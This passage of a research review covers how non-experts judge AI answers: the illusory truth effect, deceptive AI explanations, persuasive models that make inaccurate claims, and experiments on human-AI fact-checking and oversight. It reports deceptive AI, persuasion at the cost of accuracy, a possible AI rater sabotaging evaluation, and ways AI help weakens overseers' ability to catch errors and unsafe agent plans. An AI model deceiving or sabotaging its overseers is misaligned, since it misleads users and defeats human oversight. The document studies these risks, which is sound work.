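- knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]
- fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose a person has a 90% chance of retrieving the relevant fact and a 50% chance of saying "true" when guessing, and that repetition raises their chance of going by fluency from 10% to 30%. If they go by fluency only when they can't retrieve the fact, repetition raises acceptance of the falsehood from 5.5% to 6.5%. If fluency comes first and they draw on knowledge only when they don't go by fluency, acceptance rises from 14.5% to 33.5%. The 2015 data fitted the fluency-first model better.

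That conclusion now looks less certain. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) points out that the original knowledge-first model had more parameters than the data could determine, and that it assumed people retrieve knowledge as easily for false statements as for true ones. With both problems fixed, the two models fit seven earlier data sets about equally well.

The 2025 paper then reports a new experiment in which 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and obvious falsehoods. Repetition had an effect of d = 0.37 on true statements, 0.25 on plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on obvious ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, while the fluency-first model fitted them poorly.

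In a second experiment, 126 students saw a fact before each statement. Some of these facts were relevant. For example, students were reminded that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not before they saw a claim about which aircraft has no engine. A relevant fact nearly doubled the standardised difference between responses to true and false statements, from 2.21 to 4.13. It did not detectably change the effect of repetition. Even the better of the two models fitted these data imperfectly. Knowledge seems to protect people more than the title of the 2015 paper suggests, though not completely. A judge of AI answers often lacks the relevant fact, and both models predict the most harm in that case.

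### When fluency is a reasonable cue

People have some reason to rely on fluency when judging whether a statement is true. A statement is easier to process when it fits what the reader already knows, and people usually repeat the true answer to a question more often than any particular wrong one. Writing clearly about a subject has also usually required some understanding of it.

Fluency helps readers judge truth only to the extent that it is more common among true statements than among false ones. Suppose that half of all statements are true, and that 60% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones read fluently. A fluent statement then has a 67% chance of being true. If a writing tool makes 95% of both kinds fluent, the chance falls to 50%, and fluency no longer helps. A reader who keeps relying on it will accept more falsehoods, even if they are just as careful as before.

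Friendliness and detailed explanations can lose their value in the same way. A language model can produce them very easily, and training on raters' approval may reward them.

### Explanations for false claims

In 2023, Spitale and colleagues published an early test of falsehoods written by GPT-3, an AI model from 2020. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises the results. The 697 participants, from five English-speaking countries, could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. Their average score for recognising false tweets was 0.92 when a person had written them and 0.89 when GPT-3 had. The difference was statistically reliable but small, and most people still recognised the false tweets.

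Later work also examined AI that judges claims. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had 1,192 Americans rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true". After each rating, an AI system gave its verdict and the participant could revise the rating. About half of the verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3.

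Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines, and lowered belief in true ones, more than an incorrect verdict alone did. For example, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation called this true and described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. Deceptive explanations also persuaded people more than honest ones did, though this may be partly because honest feedback could do little to change the beliefs of people who had already answered correctly.

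People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably protected, and neither were those with less trust in AI. The logic of the explanation mattered more. Danry and colleagues found that an explanation was less convincing when its conclusion did not follow from its reasons. For example, the reasons given in support of a headline about the broadcaster Newsmax planning to expand were that Newsmax backed Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both could be true without the company having any plan to expand.

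The researchers selected the explanations for quality, so the results are better evidence of what a deliberate deceiver could do than of what an ordinary chatbot does by accident. At least one reference label also looks wrong. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats the reply that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

### Persuasion by volume of facts

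The largest study of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after.

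Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Supplying facts and evidence was the most successful of eight strategies, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive.

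The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation and used an AI system with web search to rate their accuracy. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. 81% of the claims were accurate, but several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

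| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a reward model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on previously persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to use fabricated information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

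Instructions to use facts had a similar cost. With them, 62% of the March version's claims were accurate, against 78% with other instructions.

The last row of the table suggests that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. Models told to fabricate made more false claims but persuaded no better. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards treating inaccuracy as a by-product of making many claims. A model pushed to supply many facts seems to run out of accurate ones, while the listener responds to how many there are.

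In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. This amounts to between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. The study doesn't give a false acceptance rate because it measured political opinions, and someone may change their mind about a policy without believing every claim they heard. It does show that the amount of evidence a model presents can be a poor guide to how good that evidence is.

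### A warm chatbot that was wrong half the time

People at home can check what a chatbot tells them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether being able to check prevents over-reliance (following an AI when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right).

The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with four options. A chatbot's answer, with links to sources, appeared beside each question. The chatbot was correct on three randomly chosen questions and wrong on the other three. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or use anything else they liked. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

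The questions were ones that chatbots often get wrong because sources conflict. One was which non-primate animals first showed they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but the version of the chatbot that gave wrong answers gave Asian elephants, which passed a better-known test in 2006.

The researchers randomly gave each participant a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm one presented the same content with emojis and emotional language, opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose its answer (log-odds 0.72, p = .030). For a typical participant, the estimated chance of choosing the wrong answer rose from about 35% to about 53%. The standard error is large, so the true odds with the warm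 style could plausibly be anywhere from 8% higher to nearly four times as high.

Warmth made people more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy. Both results are possible because each question had three wrong options, so warmth may have drawn some people from another wrong answer to the chatbot's. The study may also have been too small to detect a loss of accuracy. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect of warmth when the chatbot was wrong, but the estimate for correct answers was almost as large (0.66, p = .057). A simpler reading is that warmth makes people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong, which is harmful when it is wrong. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining their decisions, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

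The table gives the estimated change in the odds of a correct answer. A value of 1 means no difference, and an asterisk marks statistically significant results. Except for warmth, which the researchers assigned at random, these are all correlations, and each value is for an increase of one standard deviation.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warm instead of neutral chatbot | 1.9 | 0.7 |
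| Trust in chatbots | 1.7* | 0.7* |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.2* | 2.5* |
| Feeling of familiarity with the topic | 1.4* | 0.6* |
| Knowledge of AI terms | 0.9 | 1.5* |
| Number of AI sources visited | 1.7* | 1.1 |
| Number of other web pages visited | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Trust and suspicion mostly changed how often people agreed with the chatbot, so trust helped when the chatbot was right and hurt when it was wrong, while suspicion did the reverse. Knowledge of AI was more useful. People who knew more about AI gave better answers when the chatbot was wrong, and their answers were not clearly worse when it was right.

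Checking was largely a matter of habit. 82 people visited at least one ordinary web page for every one of the six questions, while 63 never visited any. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked correct and wrong answers, so the wrong answers evidently did not look suspicious enough to prompt a search.

Over all questions, visiting more AI sources (other chatbots or AI search summaries) predicted higher accuracy, while visiting more ordinary web pages did not. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI tool could be a useful strategy, but their follow-up analysis found that the same person was no more accurate on the questions where they used more AI sources. People who used more AI sources than others were more accurate, but this may simply be because people who are good at such tasks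 tend to use more of them. The table also shows a clear association only when the chatbot was already right, so a second AI may have done more to reassure people about good answers than to help them spot bad ones.

The questions probably put web search at a disadvantage, because the researchers picked topics on which web pages disagree. One question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, and the answer could be 2000 or 2009, depending on whether Estonia's earlier law counts. Many people also left the study rather than install the extension, so those who stayed may have been unusually comfortable with technology.

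### What reduces these effects

Asking people to judge a statement's truth when they first read it can reduce the illusory truth effect. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.10 when people had done this, compared with 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task. Earlier studies suggest that this protection fades after about two days. Even so, someone reviewing a long AI answer might do better to judge each claim as they read it than to give one overall verdict at the end.

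General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference in the meta-analysis, whether people saw them before first reading the statements or before the test. The standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is a warning of this kind. Specific information worked much better. People who learned that a particular statement was false, or came from an unreliable source, later rated it as less true on average than a new statement. But simple "false" labels showed no reliable benefit, and some of these comparisons are based on very few studies. Specific corrections also require someone who already knows the answer, and non-expert oversight is meant for cases where such a person is unavailable or too expensive.

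Conversation with an AI can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that after people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory. The same ability to produce relevant evidence quickly can therefore move people towards the truth or away from it, and they can't tell which from how convincing the conversation feels.

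### Cues that remain informative

A cue remains useful if it is harder to produce for a false claim than for a true one. Logical support partly meets this test, since people in the experiment by Danry and colleagues believed explanations less when the conclusions did not follow. But a valid argument can start from a false premise, so readers also have to check the premises. Agreement between sources helps too, provided they do not share the same errors.

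The reader still has to look up references and precise details. Checking everything in a long answer may take too long, but the reader can check a random sample. If 30% of 22 claims are false, as in the most persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues describe, a reader who correctly checks five at random will find at least one false claim more than 80% of the time. The sample has to be random because a reader who checks only the claims that sound doubtful will tend to miss the fluent false ones.

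## Google DeepMind's test of AI help for human fact-checkers

A person checking an AI's answer claim by claim can give part of the work to another AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot. They measured how accurately members of the public and an AI fact-checker each judged the sentences alone, then tried several ways of combining the two.

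The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters saw the user's question and the full answer but judged only one sentence. In an example from the paper, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to judge is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae," where "these elements" refers to phosphorus and nitrogen. Three people trained in fact-checking had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the reference label.

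For the first wave of experiments, the team recruited 475 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. They could search the web but had no AI help. Individual participants agreed with the reference label 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had five or six ratings on average, and the most common verdict was right 80.6% of the time, though the paper's appendix gives 84.7% for this majority vote. The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time.

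Newer models also outperform laypeople on factual questions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with majority votes of people recruited through Prolific. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the model scored 98.3% and the people scored 81.7%. On another set, FACTS Search, the model scored 86.7% and the people scored 69.4%.

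Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved in rating even if the AI is more accurate and letting it do all the rating would be simplest. One is the risk that a future AI rater might deliberately sabotage the process. People can also improve accuracy now if they make different mistakes from the AI and someone can work out which cases to give them.

### How the AI reached a verdict and a confidence score

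The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on demonstrations by skilled human raters. It split a sentence into factual claims and searched the web for evidence for and against each one. It then selected word-for-word quotes from the results, explained what they showed and gave a verdict on each claim. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

The AI could reach different verdicts on the same sentence, and the researchers used this variation to measure its confidence. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded any output that broke the required format, which left an average of about 33 outputs per sentence. The AI's rating was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the percentage of the remaining outputs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs called a sentence accurate, the AI's rating was "accurate" with 61%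 confidence. Since the AI answered only "accurate" or "inaccurate", its confidence could not be lower than 50%.

These scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning the AI's accuracy rose roughly in line with its confidence. But the method measures how consistent the AI's answers are, so an AI that makes the same mistake every time will get a confidence score of 100%.

### Giving people the least confident cases

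The researchers kept the AI's rating when its confidence was above 62% and used the crowd's majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. They call this confidence-based hybridization. The table shows why it worked. Its figures for the more confident cases are derived from the paper's other numbers.

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI correct | Lay majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
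| Above 62% | 1,638 | About 92% | About 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The AI's accuracy fell by about 32 points on the low-confidence sentences, while the crowd's fell by only 11. The crowd was right about roughly 30 more of these sentences than the AI was. That is 1.6% of the full set, so total accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, a statistically significant gain (p = .012).

However, people never saw the AI's confident mistakes. The AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, about 125 of them above the confidence cut-off. Even if the crowd had judged all 280 low-confidence sentences correctly, total accuracy would have reached only 93.5%. Confidence-based hybridization therefore offers little protection against an AI that is consistently wrong about a subject.

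The gain may also be somewhat smaller on new material. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the most accurate on these same sentences, and acknowledge that they did not set it on separate data. Reassuringly, a range of other cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

In a second wave, the team tested whether the AI could help people with the cases that were hard for the AI. People were already better than the AI at these cases, so its advice might mislead them. The team compared ten separate groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two AI outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts.

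The table gives the average accuracy of individuals in five of the groups on the 280 low-confidence sentences. "AI right" and "AI wrong" refer to the AI's overall verdict, whether or not participants saw it.

| What participants saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
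| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (implied by the other figures) |
| Two outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Quoted evidence helped people when the AI's verdict was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts gave people the highest accuracy when the AI was right, but made them much less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Search results alone made little difference, so the useful part of the AI's work seems to have been picking out the relevant quotes.

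When the AI was wrong, its verdict probably caused most of the drop in people's accuracy. People who saw only a verdict and a confidence score were significantly less accurate on these sentences than unaided people (p = .042), while people who saw evidence and reasoning without a verdict were not. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy, but not by a statistically significant amount.

Participants over-relied on the AI even though the researchers had warned them in several places that its output could be misleading. In a further experiment, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. Every form of AI help also made people slower.

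The evidence that verdicts with reasoning did harm is strong (p < .001), but the overall benefit of quoted evidence is less certain. Quoted evidence was the best of nine forms of help (p = .023). If none of the nine had any effect, the chance that at least one would look this much better than no help could be as high as one in ten.

To test majority votes by people who saw quoted evidence, the team ran another round with 264 people. On the 280 sentences, individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority votes were right 84.5% of the time. Using these votes for the low-confidence cases brought total accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% using the unaided votes from the first wave. The difference was statistically significant (p = .001), but this round was open to people who had taken part before, so its participants may have been more skilled than those in the first wave.

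### After the raters had practised

In a third wave, unaided individuals were right about 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%. Many people in the pool had gained experience from earlier rounds or from other teams' fact-checking tasks. Some of the weaker raters may also have stopped taking part, which would have raised the average without anyone improving.

On the 280 low-confidence sentences, unaided individuals were 74.1% accurate, slightly better than people with quoted evidence had done in the second wave. Evidence no longer made a detectable difference to accuracy, but showing the AI's full output, including verdicts and confidence, lowered it to 70.0% (p = .004).

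| Who rated the 280 low-confidence sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| AI only | 87.7% |
| Unaided majority, first wave | 89.3% |
| Evidence-assisted majority, between the second and third waves | 91.3% |
| Unaided majority, third wave | 90.3% |
| Evidence-assisted majority, third wave | 90.5% |
| Majority shown the full AI output, third wave | 88.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI beat the AI alone every time, but all the rounds used the same sentences, so it is unclear whether the method works on others. The benefit of evidence was much less consistent. Practice may account for much of the two-point gain that first appeared to come from evidence, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. They conclude that developers need to keep adapting AI help as raters improve. If a company tested its tools only on new raters, those tools might make its experienced raters worse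 without the company noticing.

### What counted as correct and as an AI error

Accuracy in this study means agreement with trained human raters, not with experts on each subject. The researchers reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, but the paper's main result, the difference between 87.7% and 91.3%, depends on only about 69 difficult sentences. The raters may well have disagreed more about sentences on which the AI was inconsistent, and a few wrong labels there would matter more than elsewhere.

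The scoring may also have favoured the AI. If crowdworkers called a sentence unsupported or disputed, the researchers counted that as a verdict of "inaccurate". If they said they could not assess it, the researchers marked the answer wrong, whereas the AI always gave a definite verdict. The AI had also learned from trained raters, though not the ones who supplied the reference labels, so it may have picked up conventions that crowdworkers did not know. For example, the instructions allowed raters to treat an opinion as accurate if it was reasonable and widely held. Some of the gap between the AI and the crowd may reflect familiarity with the rules of the task.

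The definition of an AI error matters even more for the results on evidence. Jain and colleagues classified the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict disagreed with the label. But the AI could have found good evidence and then misread it. In that case, a person who saw only the quotes would have had enough to reach the right answer, and would not have been misled by the AI's misreading because the researchers had hidden it.

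The finding that evidence did no harm when the AI was wrong may therefore hold only when the evidence is sound. The system guaranteed that every quote appeared in the search results, but a quote could still be irrelevant or come from an unreliable source. An AI that selected quotes to mislead would be a much harder test. To find out how well people cope with bad evidence, researchers would have to judge the evidence separately from the verdict. Jain and colleagues say this would measure over-reliance more accurately.

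### Evidence and explanations in other experiments

An earlier experiment found that AI explanations can do more harm than source passages. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Accuracy was 59% without help, 73% with passages from Wikipedia and 74% with an explanation by GPT-3.5. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it were right 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who read passages and 49% for those without help. Showing the passages and the explanation together was no better than showing the passages alone.

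*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT's fact-checks of 40 political headlines with 2,159 Americans. ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only three of the 20 true ones. Its fact-checks did not improve participants' discernment between true and false headlines, while fact-checks by people improved it by 18 points. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points. Both experiments used early models, so their accuracy figures are out of date, but newer work has found similar effects on people.

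Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as the threats to an animal or the main finding of a study. The researchers arranged for about 30% of these details to be wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation by an AI.

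The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but their readiness to accept the AI's answers did. With 30% of the answers wrong, these two figures are enough to estimate the false acceptance rate:

false acceptance rate = (30% + share of all answers accepted − accuracy) ÷ 60%.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
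| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Share of all answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Estimated false acceptance rate | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Estimated discernment | 65 points | 65 points | 39 points |

People who read the AI's explanations accepted about three in five wrong answers. They trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the other groups did, but they did not trust the explanations more than those groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

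The explanations in this experiment were unusually one-sided because the researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes pointed out the error anyway. Participants expected a more neutral check, since their instructions said that a different AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct. The 60% false acceptance rate therefore better reflects how people respond when an AI defends a given answer than how they respond to an independent AI check.

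For answers that were lists or summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with only three paragraphs from it, though that difference could be due to chance. A few paragraphs can leave out information that a reader needs to judge whether a summary is complete.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Show me the evidence*. Their experiment used 208 participants and eight claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw an AI's verdict, a certainty score and buttons that opened two evidence documents. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

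Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed these rates. Participants also read the evidence far more often than people in earlier studies had followed links to sources. In total, 64% opened both documents for every claim, probably in part because the documents were on the same page as the verdict. This share was highest among people who saw no explanation (83%, against 55% and 57% in the other two groups), so an explanation may partly replace reading the evidence even when it does not mislead.

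These results are compatible with DeepMind's. Jain and colleagues compared people who saw the AI's verdict with people who did not. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, everyone saw a verdict and could read the evidence, so the study cannot show whether hiding the verdict would have prevented more mistakes or how much the evidence helped. The explanations also differed from DeepMind's in that they quoted specific parts of the evidence and described how these affected the verdict or the AI's certainty. Several participants said that mismatches between the explanation and the documents helped them spot mistakes.

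Warren and colleagues also made the task easier in some ways. Participants could ask for more research instead of deciding whether a claim was true, and the instructions told them to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. The researchers left out the names of the sources, so no one could read laterally. Some participants looked for other signs of quality and found evidence more credible when it contained statistics. A system that shows evidence without its source may therefore encourage people to judge the evidence by how it looks.

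### When people and AI do better together

DeepMind's results also fit a pattern in the wider research on people working with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all the experiments, a person saw the AI's advice and made the final decision. The meta-analysis measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g.

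People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Adding explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference on average.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that illustrates the pattern. People did two tasks and saw an AI's predictions before answering. The AI was 73% accurate at each task.

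| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel task, people did not know enough to tell when the AI was wrong, and they overruled it often enough to make the result worse.

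This helps explain why DeepMind divided the cases first. The AI did better than the crowd overall, but people did better on the 280 low-confidence sentences. Giving people the AI's advice on every sentence would probably have produced worse results than the AI alone. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero (0.22, with an interval of −0.42 to 0.87).

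The meta-analysis may be too pessimistic about explanations, because participants seldom had a chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers it covered and found that only ten included conditions that told participants the correct answer after each case. When participants got explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), though the credible interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between them may explain the pattern. Feedback also requires someone who already knows the correct answer.

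Later attempts to extend DeepMind's method to other tasks have been much less successful. Xu and colleagues, a team that included Jain, tested it on 1,586 questions covering general knowledge, long documents and deception detection. On the test portion, choosing between the AI and human answers by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and the people right on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

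On questions that the researchers selected for low AI confidence, unaided people did worse than the AI (28.4% correct versus 37.7%), whereas DeepMind found the reverse. Handing these questions to people would have made the combined result worse. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, they reached 38.3%, but mainly because they adopted suggestions that happened to be correct.

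*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, in which 416 raters made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deception by AI systems and unsafe plans by AI agents. Majority votes of three unaided people were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which models make many mistakes, so the narrow gap does not mean that laypeople have caught up with AI.

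People and the model often failed on different items. People were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, so someone who always knew whose answer to choose would have scored 78.0% (the model's 65.3% plus 12.7%). People's errors also overlapped less with a model's errors than two models' errors did with each other, so a human opinion added more new information than a second AI's opinion.

None of the methods the researchers tried came close to the 78% ceiling. They tested 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and human and AI answers. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the results, average accuracy was 0.3 points lower than using only the human answers or only the AI answers, whichever was more accurate. DeepMind's confidence scores were well suited to a single, fairly uniform task, and nobody has shown that similar scores can reliably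 divide work between humans and AI across many different tasks.

People with AI help were also worse at catching the model's errors. When Sonnet was wrong, unaided majorities were right 36.7% of the time, but majorities who had seen three possible answers from the AI were right only 20.6% of the time. In a second kind of help, Gemini broke each task into smaller questions and suggested answers to most of them. When Gemini was wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with this help. Overall human accuracy still rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, because people did better when the model was right. The researchers did not treat these comparisons as causal, but the same pattern appeared with both kinds of help.

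For oversight, the loss could matter more than the gain. When shown detailed plans for unsafe actions by AI agents, a majority of fact-checkers working without AI help failed to recognise the danger in 10.3% of cases. The figure was 18.8% with the AI's three suggested answers and 15.1% with the smaller questions.

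## Laypeople checking an AI that is usually right

If an AI is right three times out of four, someone who accepts all its answers will be too. Checking takes time, so it should improve on that accuracy or at least catch some errors. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which non-experts questioned an AI or researched its answers and still did no better than if they had always deferred to it. An earlier experiment had much more encouraging results.

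### The 2022 experiment with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues gave people two tasks that were hard for them and for the AI of the time. In one, they answered multiple-choice exam questions, many on specialist subjects. In the other, they answered questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left too little time to read the whole text. Participants could chat freely with a language model but could not search the web. The table shows average accuracy for the four people whose results counted in each task.

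| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model with the best prompting method tried | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. They had worked out ways to question it, such as asking for individual facts before asking for an answer, or turning each option into a separate true-or-false question. They often reset the conversation between questions because the model tended to repeat earlier mistakes. In the reading task, they asked for quotes and looked for them in the text.

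Cross-examination is less useful when the model keeps making the same mistake. One exam question was which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. The correct answer was authoritarian leadership. A participant reset the conversation twice and asked about two of the options separately, as the technique recommends. Each time, the model confidently labeled the option false. The participant then chose democratic leadership. The model's replies conflicted on whether "democratic" or "participative" leadership had worked best, but neither pointed to the right answer.

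Access to the model also made people overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, above their accuracy of 75%. When the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor could not. This probably didn't help them much, since their accuracy rose by less than one percentage point from the first half of the work to the second. Researchers still use the experiment's design, which is called sandwiching. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who direct a model to write software.

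### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations from the 2022 experiment and found that wrong answers to the exam questions tended to follow longer conversations. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The reading task showed no such pattern.

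This fits a strategy of answering the questions one knows and accepting the model's answer to the others, which requires no skill at catching the model's mistakes. It does not show that asking more questions made people less accurate, because a hard question can lead to both a long conversation and a wrong answer.

A rough calculation shows how well this could work. Suppose people know the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guess among four options on the rest. Alone, they would score about 57%, as the participants did. If they instead take the model's answer whenever they don't know, and it is right on 57% of those questions, their accuracy is

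43% + 57% × 57% ≈ 75%.

People working with the model achieved this same score. The match does not prove that they used this strategy, and the calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate on questions people know and questions they don't. But the calculation shows that a team can do much better than either member alone, even if the person never spots an error on an unfamiliar subject.

This advantage shrinks as models improve. If a person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right on a share m, the strategy adds k × (1 − m) to the model's own score. With k at 43%, the gain is 18 points for a model that is 57% accurate, 4 points at 90% and less than 1 point at 98%. In practice, the gain may shrink faster, because the questions a strong model still gets wrong are likely ones laypeople can't answer either.

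### Questioning a model that was right three times in four

For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that most people know little about. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, and each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language with strict formal rules. Participants scored 55% before consulting the model, only slightly better than guessing.

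Participants then questioned GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, typically spending about seven minutes on each question. The instructions taught them the techniques from the 2022 experiment but told them not to look anything up. Each person got four questions, three of which the model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

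Their accuracy rose to 71%, but this was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer (p = .007). Each of the 192 people had one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) answered it correctly. The overall score implies that people were right about 82% of the time when the model's original answer was right. Compared with always deferring, they gained about 9 percentage points by rejecting wrong answers and lost about 13 by rejecting right ones.

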